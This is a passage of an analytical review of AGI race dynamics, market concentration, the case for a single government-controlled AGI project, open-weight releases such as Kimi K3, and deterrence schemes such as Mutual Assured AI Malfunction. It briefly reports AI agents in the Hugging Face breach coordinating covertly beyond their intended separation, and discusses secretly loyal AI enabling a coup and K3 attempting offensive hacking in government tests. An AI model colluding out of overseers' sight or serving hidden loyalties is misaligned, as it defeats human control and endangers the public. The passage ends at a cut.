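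*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, greater danger makes restraint easier. The two models differ on how much one firm can reduce the danger by holding back. The size of the catastrophe matters to a firm's decision if the firm can reduce the danger a lot, but not if the others will cause the same catastrophe without it.

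Whether today's five to a dozen frontier developers are above or below the critical size depends on how large the prize and the danger are, and nobody can measure either with confidence.

### When more resources make firms safer

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving firms more money and computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic when the market is smaller than the critical size, but more likely to be catastrophic when the market is larger.

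Discounting probably explains this. When every firm has more resources, the race will end sooner, so each firm gives the outcome more weight today. In the two-firm example, a firm expects to gain 28, which is worth more if it comes sooner. The firm then has more to lose by cutting corners, so it spends a larger share on safety. In the five-firm example, a firm expects to lose 12, which is worse if it comes sooner. That leaves the firm with less to protect and more reason to gamble on winning.

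This complicates proposals to limit computing power. In a crowded market, a cap on each firm's resources would delay AGI and make it safer. With only two or three firms, the same cap would delay AGI but could make it more dangerous. A government would have to decide whether the delay was worth that risk, which depends on whether anyone would use the extra time well.

### Mergers, commitments and a public competitor

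Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider four kinds of policy, including resource limits and consolidation, and find that each can help in some circumstances. Consolidation reduces the pressure on firms to put resources into speed. Dziuda suggests combining it with support, so that the remaining firms have room for both safety and new capabilities. Consolidation would need to come first, because supporting firms in a crowded market would increase the danger.

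Firms could also commit themselves to caution. If one firm convincingly promises to spend more on safety and move more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This is more hopeful than Gan's conclusion about a lone lab, perhaps partly because a firm that spends more on safety also makes AGI less dangerous if it wins, whereas Gan's lab only slows its capability research and keeps its safety share the same. The promise has to be credible, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause has made such promises harder to believe.

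The most unusual proposal is for the government to enter the race with its own project that puts safety before speed. An extra competitor would normally make the race more dangerous, but a cautious one gives the world a safer route to AGI. UChicago Harris reports that it could also make private firms more careful. Losing to a cautious rival is less likely to end in catastrophe, so firms have less reason to take risks to win.

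UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as pursuing something similar. However, no Swiss project is near the frontier, and a public project can affect private firms in this way only if they think it might win. The government would have to spend on the scale of the largest companies and stay cautious even when its project fell behind, when the pressure to hurry would be greatest.

There is a little experimental evidence about that pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on their position in the race, what their opponent did and how the first round went. These findings came from unplanned exploratory analysis, and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it. The experiment also used a single competitive structure, so it doesn't show whether people take more risks against four rivals than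 against one.

### Whether the market will concentrate by itself

Governments may not have to arrange mergers to get fewer developers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why the market for large AI models could shrink to a few firms, or one. Training a model costs a great deal, but running it for another customer costs little, so a developer with more customers can spread the training cost over all of them. It can also spread that cost across many markets, because one model can do many jobs, from copyediting to checking code. Economists call these advantages economies of scale and scope. If they are strong enough, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, which makes the industry a natural monopoly.

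The number of firms a market can support depends on whether training costs or revenues grow faster. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a frontier developer spends $1 billion a year on training, and that customers pay the industry $5 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. If the developers share this margin equally, five can cover their training costs. If training costs then triple each year while the margin only doubles, the market can support three developers after one year, two after two years and one after three. If both triple, it can still support five. Spending on computing for frontier training grew about threefold a year over the 15 years that Korinek and Vipra review, but they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster in future.

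They compare the AI market to the early market for digital platforms, where many firms entered, lost money for years and mostly disappeared, leaving a few to earn monopoly profits. Developers can also disappear without a formal merger. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licensing deal. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes another way the number of developers could fall. In its model, firms competing for most of the market invest more than the benefits to society justify, and such booms tend to end badly.

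AI models differ from social networks in some ways that favor competition. A person who uses ChatGPT gains little when other people join. Developers can train on the data users generate, but that data isn't the main source of improvement in the models. Korinek and Vipra worry more about what they call an intelligence feedback loop, in which the lab with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster and pulls further ahead.

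So far, predictions of monopoly have not come true. When Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three only 17 months after its founding.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that this was no accident. They count only about three developers at the frontier, fewer than most counts, but point out that a developer willing to be six months late can match the leaders for a fraction of the cost. Each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in computing power, while better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level. They also argue that user data matters less now that developers improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, because engineers can build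 the practice environments without many customers.

An article in Lawfare questions whether AI development is a race, because knowledge spreads between developers. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A leader that speeds up may therefore help its rivals speed up too. The article also argues that AI development has no finish line. If so, the race models overstate the reward for being first, and therefore the benefit of having fewer competitors. Merging today's leaders would also have little lasting effect if newcomers could quickly learn what those leaders know.

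But a six-month lag is harmless only while progress is fairly steady. In an accelerating takeoff like Gan's, it would leave a follower far behind, and the intelligence feedback loop could cause such an acceleration. A market could therefore have many good suppliers for years while only one or two developers are in a position to reach the most dangerous capabilities first.

### What a monopoly would cost

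The race models mostly leave out customers. Armstrong and colleagues include only the teams, and Gan leaves consumers' gains out of what the labs maximize. A monopolist can charge more and offer worse products than competing firms. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, so customers were getting most of the benefit of competition. They could lose a great deal under a monopoly, especially if AI came to do much of the economy's work. A monopolist could also refuse to serve some customers or favor its own products. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing the rules that stop electricity companies from discriminating between similar customers.

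A company with great economic importance would also have political influence. Korinek and Vipra expect that a firm that controlled AGI alone would have power far beyond the economy, so they see competition policy as a way to limit a firm's power as well as its prices. How the firm's owner might abuse that power is a separate question from how fast the firm would develop AI.

Having fewer independent companies would also reduce variety, because fewer people would decide independently which ideas to try. This applies to safety research as much as to products. If one developer's approach to alignment turns out to be wrong, another developer's may still be right, but a monopoly might never have funded the second approach.

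But some economists don't think more competition is always better for customers. Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power encourages innovation, as patents do, because firms invest more when they expect to keep some of the profit. They would leave the AI industry alone for now, even if it became somewhat concentrated.

Competition can improve safety when customers care about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The product firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little, because others get part of the benefit. The paper covers toxicity, misuse and misinformation, some of which customers can notice and avoid. Choosing a different product wouldn't protect them in the same way from a catastrophe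 that hit everyone, including people who never bought one. Tsoy's model also has only one provider, so we can't use it to judge whether several would do better.

Measures that protect competition can also conflict with safety. To weaken the intelligence feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring labs to share research and encouraging them to release open models. They warn that neither would be acceptable if the models were dangerous enough, and that society might then have to give up some competition. Gan finds that complete and immediate publication would slow the race, but this doesn't resolve the conflict because the analysis leaves out misuse.

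### Few developers under a common limit

The apparent case for a single developer in the race models depends on simplifying assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with no rivals gains nothing by skimping on safety, so it takes full precautions and the risk is zero. This result follows from assuming that full precautions guarantee success and that rivalry is the only reason to neglect them. A real monopolist could still make mistakes, run short of money or want its profits sooner.

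A merged developer would also ignore part of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the people harmed are neither owners nor customers. A merger makes the new company count the losses that the developers used to impose on each other, but not the losses of everyone else.

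In Gan's model, a monopoly would be little safer than three labs under a common rule. A lone lab and three labs that maximize their joint profit face the same trade-off between time and risk, so they choose the same research share and run the same 5.8% risk. If each lab instead brings a fixed hazard of its own, the lone lab does better, with a risk of about 4%. In both cases, nearly all of the reduction from the unrestrained race's 75% risk comes from removing the rivalry, which a common rule can do while leaving customers a choice of three suppliers. The labs choose the 5.8% risk without counting the public's losses, so a government acting for the public would probably want a stricter limit, whether it regulated three developers or one.

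Having few developers would still help. Inspectors would have fewer companies to watch, and if the rule failed, a race between two or three developers would probably be less dangerous than a race between ten. The models therefore support having a small number of developers under a limit that binds them all. They offer much less support for removing all but one developer and letting it set its own pace.

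## The case for a single controlled project and the case against it

A lone company that set its own pace would still ignore most of the harm it could do to the public, but a project under government control might take that harm into account. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government moves all AGI development in the country into one project that it controls directly. The paper works out how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether to build it.

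The United States would then have a single frontier developer. The world would stay multipolar among states unless the project's lead grew so large that no other state could resist it.

### What one project could do better

A single project has no domestic rival to beat, so it can set thresholds at which work must stop and expect to keep to them. Companies find this harder. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy in 2025 already let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, suggests that the gain might be smaller than it looks. Teams inside a project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down. Competing companies also have reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research.

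One project might also be harder to steal from. Anyone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run the model themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research institute RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing them. Having several companies also gives thieves more targets. If each of five companies had a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project could therefore be easier to steal from than any one of those companies and still make a theft less likely overall. But Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, and thinks the government could secure several companies if it chose to.

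A single project would give inspectors only one organization to watch. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, technical teams report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever they scale up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. A board of technical experts votes on whether to proceed before training starts, after its first stage, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to further systems or data. Each time, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that going ahead is safe enough, and the board can approve it only by a supermajority. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run at once, but longer pauses need approval from progressively more senior people. The president can also order a halt.

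Finally, a project that combined the labs' computing power could gain time. Suppose four equal American labs each need 24 months to reach some dangerous level of capability, and their closest Chinese rival needs 30. In Gan's model, combining the four labs' computers would double the pace of progress. If progress is otherwise steady, the project would reach that level in 12 months, 18 months ahead of its rival instead of six. It could then use much of that lead for safety work before developing more capable systems. This is why Forethought thinks that speeding up American development could reduce the pressure to race.

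Bostrom's argument for a singleton applies the same reasoning to the whole world, since a singleton would have no foreign rivals either. He also argues that without one, a single state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. A singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more equally.

The case for a national project rests on four premises:

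1. The government can form the project in time.
2. The project stays ahead of developers outside it.
3. Someone can hold it to account.
4. Rival states neither attack it nor race harder because of it.

### Forming the project and staying ahead

The government may not need to nationalize any company to create a single project. The Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the supply of materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use this law to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, although it might need approval from Congress or the courts. The board would need an act of Congress to give its votes legal force.

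Time is a bigger problem. The project needs working security, tests and oversight before its models become dangerous, and in Gan's takeoff most of the danger comes at the end. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may be impossible to make a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A project the government had rushed to form to beat China might have to pause just when its backers most wanted it to continue.

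Some supporters answer that centralization will happen eventually, so the government should start designing a good project now. Forethought agrees that an early start would be better if centralization were certain, but doubts that it is. Rising training costs may leave a few developers rather than one, and a government can work with companies through defense contracts. It could also stop one company from gaining a decisive lead, for example by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

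A longer lead also depends on China not centralizing in response. In the example above, if China combined four equal labs too, its project would need 15 months instead of 30. The American lead would then be three months, half what it was before either country centralized. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could shorten it further. Forethought thinks pausing might be politically harder for a project whose purpose was to beat China, even with a longer lead.

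China may not have enough chips to respond this way, and Forethought lists this among the reasons its own conclusion could be wrong. But Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones despite far less computing power, so a shortage of chips may not hold them back as much as supporters hope.

### Who would control the project

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that technical control of AI is only half the problem, because someone must also control the people who control the AI. In Carvalho's account, investors, skilled professionals and workers have always depended on one another, and democratic institutions rest partly on that dependence. If AI and robots can do the work and the fighting, a country's output and military strength no longer depend on its population. Its elites then have less reason to pay for public education or to support a basic income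 for people who have lost their jobs. Carvalho also expects governments anxious about growth and foreign rivals to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then absorb much of the economy and become part of the security state.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. Only part of it counts against a single project. Economic concentration depends on how well the leading companies can keep competitors out, but mutual dependence could be lost even with competition, because ten competing companies could make workers as unnecessary as one government project could. Carvalho's main remedy, competition policy, would therefore do more to limit concentration than to preserve mutual dependence. However, a single project would put the most capable AI and the state's armed forces under the same leaders from the start, whereas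 Carvalho describes a gradual merger.

Forethought gives three reasons why a single project would make a coup easier. First, the project could keep its best systems to itself, because it would have no competing products to match. Second, its leaders could more easily give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve particular people, because few outsiders would have the skill to detect it. Third, there would be fewer independent centers of power to resist a coup. A company that attempted one today would have rivals with similar technology and strong reasons to expose it.

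Good design could reduce the danger. The government could restrict the project to training and safety testing, and let many private companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hastings-Woodhouse would add internal auditors, legal protection for whistleblowers and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. But Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project had become very powerful. Companies share their technology because they would otherwise lose customers, but the project's leaders would share theirs only as long as policy required it. Some of those leaders would also come from the executive branch, where a coup might begin.

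Supporters can reply that private companies are not very accountable either, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Forethought accepts that a single project would matter less if power were going to concentrate anyway. Its best guess is that centralization is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power, though Forethought is very uncertain. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts that risk much higher could accept everything Forethought says about coups and still prefer one project, provided the project really would slow down.

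### One project's mistakes

A project can also fail when its leaders are honest. Bostrom points out that when one state adopts a ruinous system, others can overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of this can happen under a bad singleton. A national project would still have foreign rivals to learn from, but most of the people in the country who could recognize its mistakes would work for it.

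To preserve some variety, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety research and a group that estimates risks independently of the people who manage those risks. Bostrom similarly suggests that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies within itself. Teams within a single project would still share an employer and a budget, so they would be weaker checks than independent companies.

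Having more independent companies build AI makes it more likely that at least one builds a safe system, but also that at least one builds a dangerous one. Having several projects is an advantage if a safe system can contain a dangerous one, but each extra project adds risk if one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### How other states might respond

A state that expects a rival to become permanently dominant has a reason to act while it still can. It might sabotage the rival's data centers, cut off its chip supply or go to war. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself quickly enough. Foreign governments can foresee this, and a national project with AGI as its declared goal would do little to reassure them. Forethought mentions a Chinese blockade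 of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, as one possible response.

A private company with a long lead could alarm other states as much as a public project could, so the danger doesn't come only from centralization. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton can be as risky as trying to create one by force. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan how it would use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away its adversaries' sovereignty. This would be "a very fine needle to thread", and if it proved impossible, the project should be willing to give up the race and turn to diplomacy.

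One project might make that diplomacy easier. A government that runs all frontier development in its country can stop it with an order, while a government with five private developers may need a new law before it can promise to stop them. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to develop ways to verify an agreement, such as controls built into AI chips. Several governments could instead run a project together, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines. States outside the joint project could still have reason to fear it.

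### The bomb and the printing press

The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in September 2026, observes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war, the United States, did so while it had a monopoly on them. Basu argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others had the bomb, and that the same may be true of AI. Basu would like the United States and China to reach an agreement, but sees no reason for the United States to go at full speed even if they don't.

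A single case is weak evidence, and this one doesn't fit the argument very well. The United States dropped both bombs in August 1945, at the end of a world war, and used no more in the four years before the first Soviet test, so restraint began under the monopoly. The case also compares states rather than developers. If the United States and China each had one national project and stayed roughly level, neither would have a monopoly. Basu's argument therefore counts against a project that leaves every other country far behind, but not against centralization within a country. Nor does it show that everyone should have dangerous technology, since only a few states have ever had the bomb.

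Naam (2026), in *Plural AI*, wants broad access to AI and compares it to the printing press rather than to nuclear technology. Pope Alexander VI tried to control the press in 1501 on the grounds that it could spread serious evils. Naam argues that broad access gives people the tools to secure their own systems, and points out that many current attacks use closed commercial models that people have tricked into misbehaving, not open-weight models. Naam still expects software intrusions to get worse in the near term, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. Naam thinks several companies with closed models would already be much better than one, and that open-weight models would add to the benefit.

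In a shorter essay, Naam argues that the burden of proof is on those who want a singleton, because more than a century of history shows the harm concentrated power can do, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. But the essay compares only two worlds, one with a single superintelligence and one with AI for almost everyone. It doesn't consider a world with a few developers under a common rule, which would avoid both a monopoly and unlimited access.

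The main objection to broad access is misuse. One reader objected to Naam's view by imagining a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If one person in a million would use a powerful AI to attempt mass murder, a billion users would include about a thousand such people, while 10,000 vetted employees would probably include none. Whether the other users could stop them depends on the weapon. Defenders can repair software after an attack, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine. Naam accepts that there will be damage, as with every technology, but thinks the proposed controls risk totalitarianism.

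Asked what would change this view, Naam named only a real belief that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk." So the disagreement with supporters of a single project is largely about how dangerous AI is, not about the value of freedom. Events so far don't settle it. Mint describes the breach of Hugging Face in July as the work of hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to operate separately but found ways to communicate and act together. The breach shows that AI systems can escape control, but not that they could cause human extinction. Stronger evidence might come too late to act on because, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, losing control of AI more powerful than ourselves would be irreversible.

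### Kimi K3, a release no American project could have stopped

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's own tests, it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on July 27 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). That day, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to AI models (Willison, 2026).

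A single American project would have had no authority over Moonshot, and it might have given Chinese companies more reason to publish their models' weights. Moonshot had so few chips that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company spread its model through other companies' computers, and that limited computing power makes this strategy more attractive. If a more secretive American project led to tighter chip controls, publishing would become even more attractive.

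A closed project could also have affected K3 by limiting distillation. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* records. If the accusation is true, an American project that sold no access to its best model would have left Moonshot with less to copy, and K3 might have been weaker or later. Better protection of Fable's weights would not have helped, because distillation requires only a model's outputs. Forethought's remedy for concentrated power is to let many companies sell access to the project's models, but that would make distillation possible again, so a single project would have to choose between sharing its technology widely and keeping it from rivals.

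K3 also tests the case for plural AI. The British and American governments' testing institutes had it attempt a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a danger to small, poorly protected organizations rather than to well-defended ones.

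Once weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the safeguards. Attacks also become cheap. Britain's AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one attempt at the same simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. But anyone can also run an open-weight model privately and adapt it to protect their own network. Naam's argument is strongest if defenders do this before attackers find them, and a small business without security staff may not do it in time.

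The same institute found that in mid-2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI sees this delay as time for defenders to prepare, if they have access to the best closed models. The delay also limits how long a single project could usefully slow down. If the gap stays the same and one project pauses alone for a year, open-weight models would catch up with it at hacking before the pause ended. The pause could last longer if followers keep up mainly by distilling the leader's models, because they would also slow down once the leader stopped improving its models and closed off access to them.

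## Balance of power and deterrence between states

States that fear a rival's AI project could attack it, build up their own strength, combine against the leader, or try to deter it with threats. Political scientists have long studied such choices among armed states, and several proposals for governing AI borrow from their work.

In a balance of power, the other states are strong enough, alone or combined, to deter any one state from trying to dominate. Having several powers doesn't guarantee a balance. If three states have military strengths of 60, 25 and 15, there is no balance, because the strongest can beat the other two together. If the strengths are 45, 30 and 25, no state can beat the other two together, but the balance still depends on the weaker two being willing to join forces, and it fails if one of them would rather make a deal with the strongest.

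### Two powers or many

In 1964, Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that war becomes less likely as the number of great powers grows. Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. Each pair can trade and bargain as well as quarrel, and a state that opposes another on one issue may need its help on the next. More powers also divide each state's attention. A state with four rivals can give each about a quarter of the attention it could give a single rival. Deutsch and Singer suggested that a quarrel needs a minimum amount of attention to grow into a war.

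Kenneth Waltz argued in the same year that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. Each of the two knows who its main enemy is and can't rely on an ally to deal with it, so it watches that enemy closely and responds promptly. When there are several powers, states can misjudge who will side with whom. They may follow a reckless ally into war, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914, or wait for someone else to stop an aggressor, as Britain and France did for much of the 1930s.

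Counting pairs of powers can't settle the dispute. Suppose each pair has a 5% chance of going to war in a given decade, independently of the others. The risk of at least one war is then 5% with two powers and about 40% with five, which form ten pairs. For five powers to be as safe as two, the risk for each pair would have to fall to about 0.5%, a tenth of its original level, even though attention falls only to a quarter. Deutsch and Singer's argument therefore depends on something like their minimum level of attention, below which quarrels rarely become wars. The Cold War's two great powers never fought each other directly, but they also had nuclear weapons, so their case doesn't settle the question either.

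Two states lead in AI, which is the arrangement Waltz preferred. But his case depends on each being able to judge the other's strength, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, expected AI to make the balance of power harder to calculate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because it leads developers to cut corners.

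### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some peaceful division to fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fail to agree on one partly because of a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong, so a state that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind several other explanations of war.

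In an example with invented numbers, states A and B divide something worth 100 in each of two years. If they fight a war in either year, each loses 20 and the winner keeps everything from then on. A has a 70% chance of winning a war in the first year, but its chances will be worse in the second because B is developing better AI.

If A attacks now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 20, which is 120. If A waits, next year B will offer it only what A could then expect from fighting.

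| | B gains a slow AI lead | B gains a fast AI lead |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning next year | 60% | 20% |
| What A can get next year | 40 | 0 |
| The most B can give A this year | 100 | 100 |
| The most A can expect from peace | 140 | 100 |
| What A expects from attacking now | 120 | 120 |
| Result | Peace is possible | A attacks |

Both states lose from the war in the right-hand column. B expects only 40 from it, so B would give A everything this year and 30 next year, keeping 70 for itself. A would also prefer that deal, which is worth 130. But A knows that B could take back the 30 next year. In this example, peace is possible only if A's chance of winning next year stays at 40% or more.

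Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, see the same problem in superintelligence. They write that an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. A state that fears a rival's future strength could also be wrong about it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller emphasizes that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, so a state could attack over a lead that doesn't exist.

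### What nuclear weapons change

If a war cost each state at least 40 instead of 20, A would expect no more than 100 from attacking, and B could always offer A enough to keep the peace. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war far above what most disputes are worth. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to change this.

Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on how large its forces were compared with its enemy's, which in turn depended on its population, economy and allies. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

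To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one the enemy launched. Fearon doubts it could do either. To carry out a first strike, the state would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test beforehand. The enemy could add decoys or choose its moves at random. If missile defenses became nearly perfect, the enemy could smuggle bombs into the country instead.

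Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more worried than Fearon. They think AI could help locate submarines and warheads, and that merely believing a rival can do this might lead a state to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert. Military AI could also shorten the time leaders have to make decisions and correct mistakes. Fearon partly agrees, accepting that a state whose deterrent seemed weaker would take countermeasures, and that these could themselves be dangerous.

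Nuclear weapons do less to prevent smaller attacks. In the fast-lead example, suppose A could damage B's data centers badly enough to keep its own chance of winning next year at 60%. A would then get 40 next year instead of nothing, so the sabotage could be worthwhile if A lost less than 40 from it, including losses from B's retaliation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to turn to this kind of sabotage. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI can expect rivals to disable its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, a maiming attack would come before the rival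 finished its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Under the plan, states would reduce the risk of accidental war by explaining beforehand what would provoke them, building data centers away from cities and letting rivals verify how those centers are used. The simplest form of the plan needs no treaty and relies only on spies, weapons and a shared understanding of the threat.

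The threat can deter a state only if its rivals can detect a dangerous project, recognize when it has gone too far, and respond effectively. Critics have identified problems with all three conditions.

Intelligence agencies can find data centers and estimate how many chips they hold, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that data centers and chip counts are unreliable signs of progress. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let its developers use less hardware. A government that watched only hardware could miss the next such advance. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Spying may make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to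 steal its secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development, calls this second argument circular in *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025). A state would need a believable threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections it couldn't tell whether a rival had done what the threat was meant to punish. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to the suspicious project, but that would look like blackmail.

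The clearest proposed threshold for when AI development has gone too far is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI objects that this threshold leaves little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, but even if it lasted many months, most of the damage could come at the end. In the takeoff Gan describes, the second half of the rise in capability takes about three months.

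An earlier threshold would be harder to define. A model trained to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research, and even its developers can't fully predict its abilities. A state could also automate its research in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But an enemy has to decide to take down a power grid, whereas a developer could reach fully automated research by improving its tools every month, without anyone deciding to defy a foreign government.

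Today's frontier AI projects are fairly easy targets for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and depend on fragile chip supply chains. But a project can survive a lot of damage. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China kept slowing each other's AI projects without stopping them.

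Sabotage might work even if it only slows a project. If the leader is six months ahead, an attack that delays it by six months removes the lead. In reply to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of MAIM made the related argument that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, not from how advanced the rival's AI is. But if the follower then moved ahead, it would become the next target.

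The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a state. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If sabotage is the only penalty, a state may as well continue its project and hope that the sabotage fails. Adding other penalties would strengthen the threat but also make a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might choose a less alarming kind of research.

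A state might not believe a rival's threat to stop its AI project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then decide that nuclear war was a more frightening risk than American domination. In Fearon's terms, China would have to show that it cared more about stopping the project than the United States cared about finishing it.

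### Vulnerable or resilient projects

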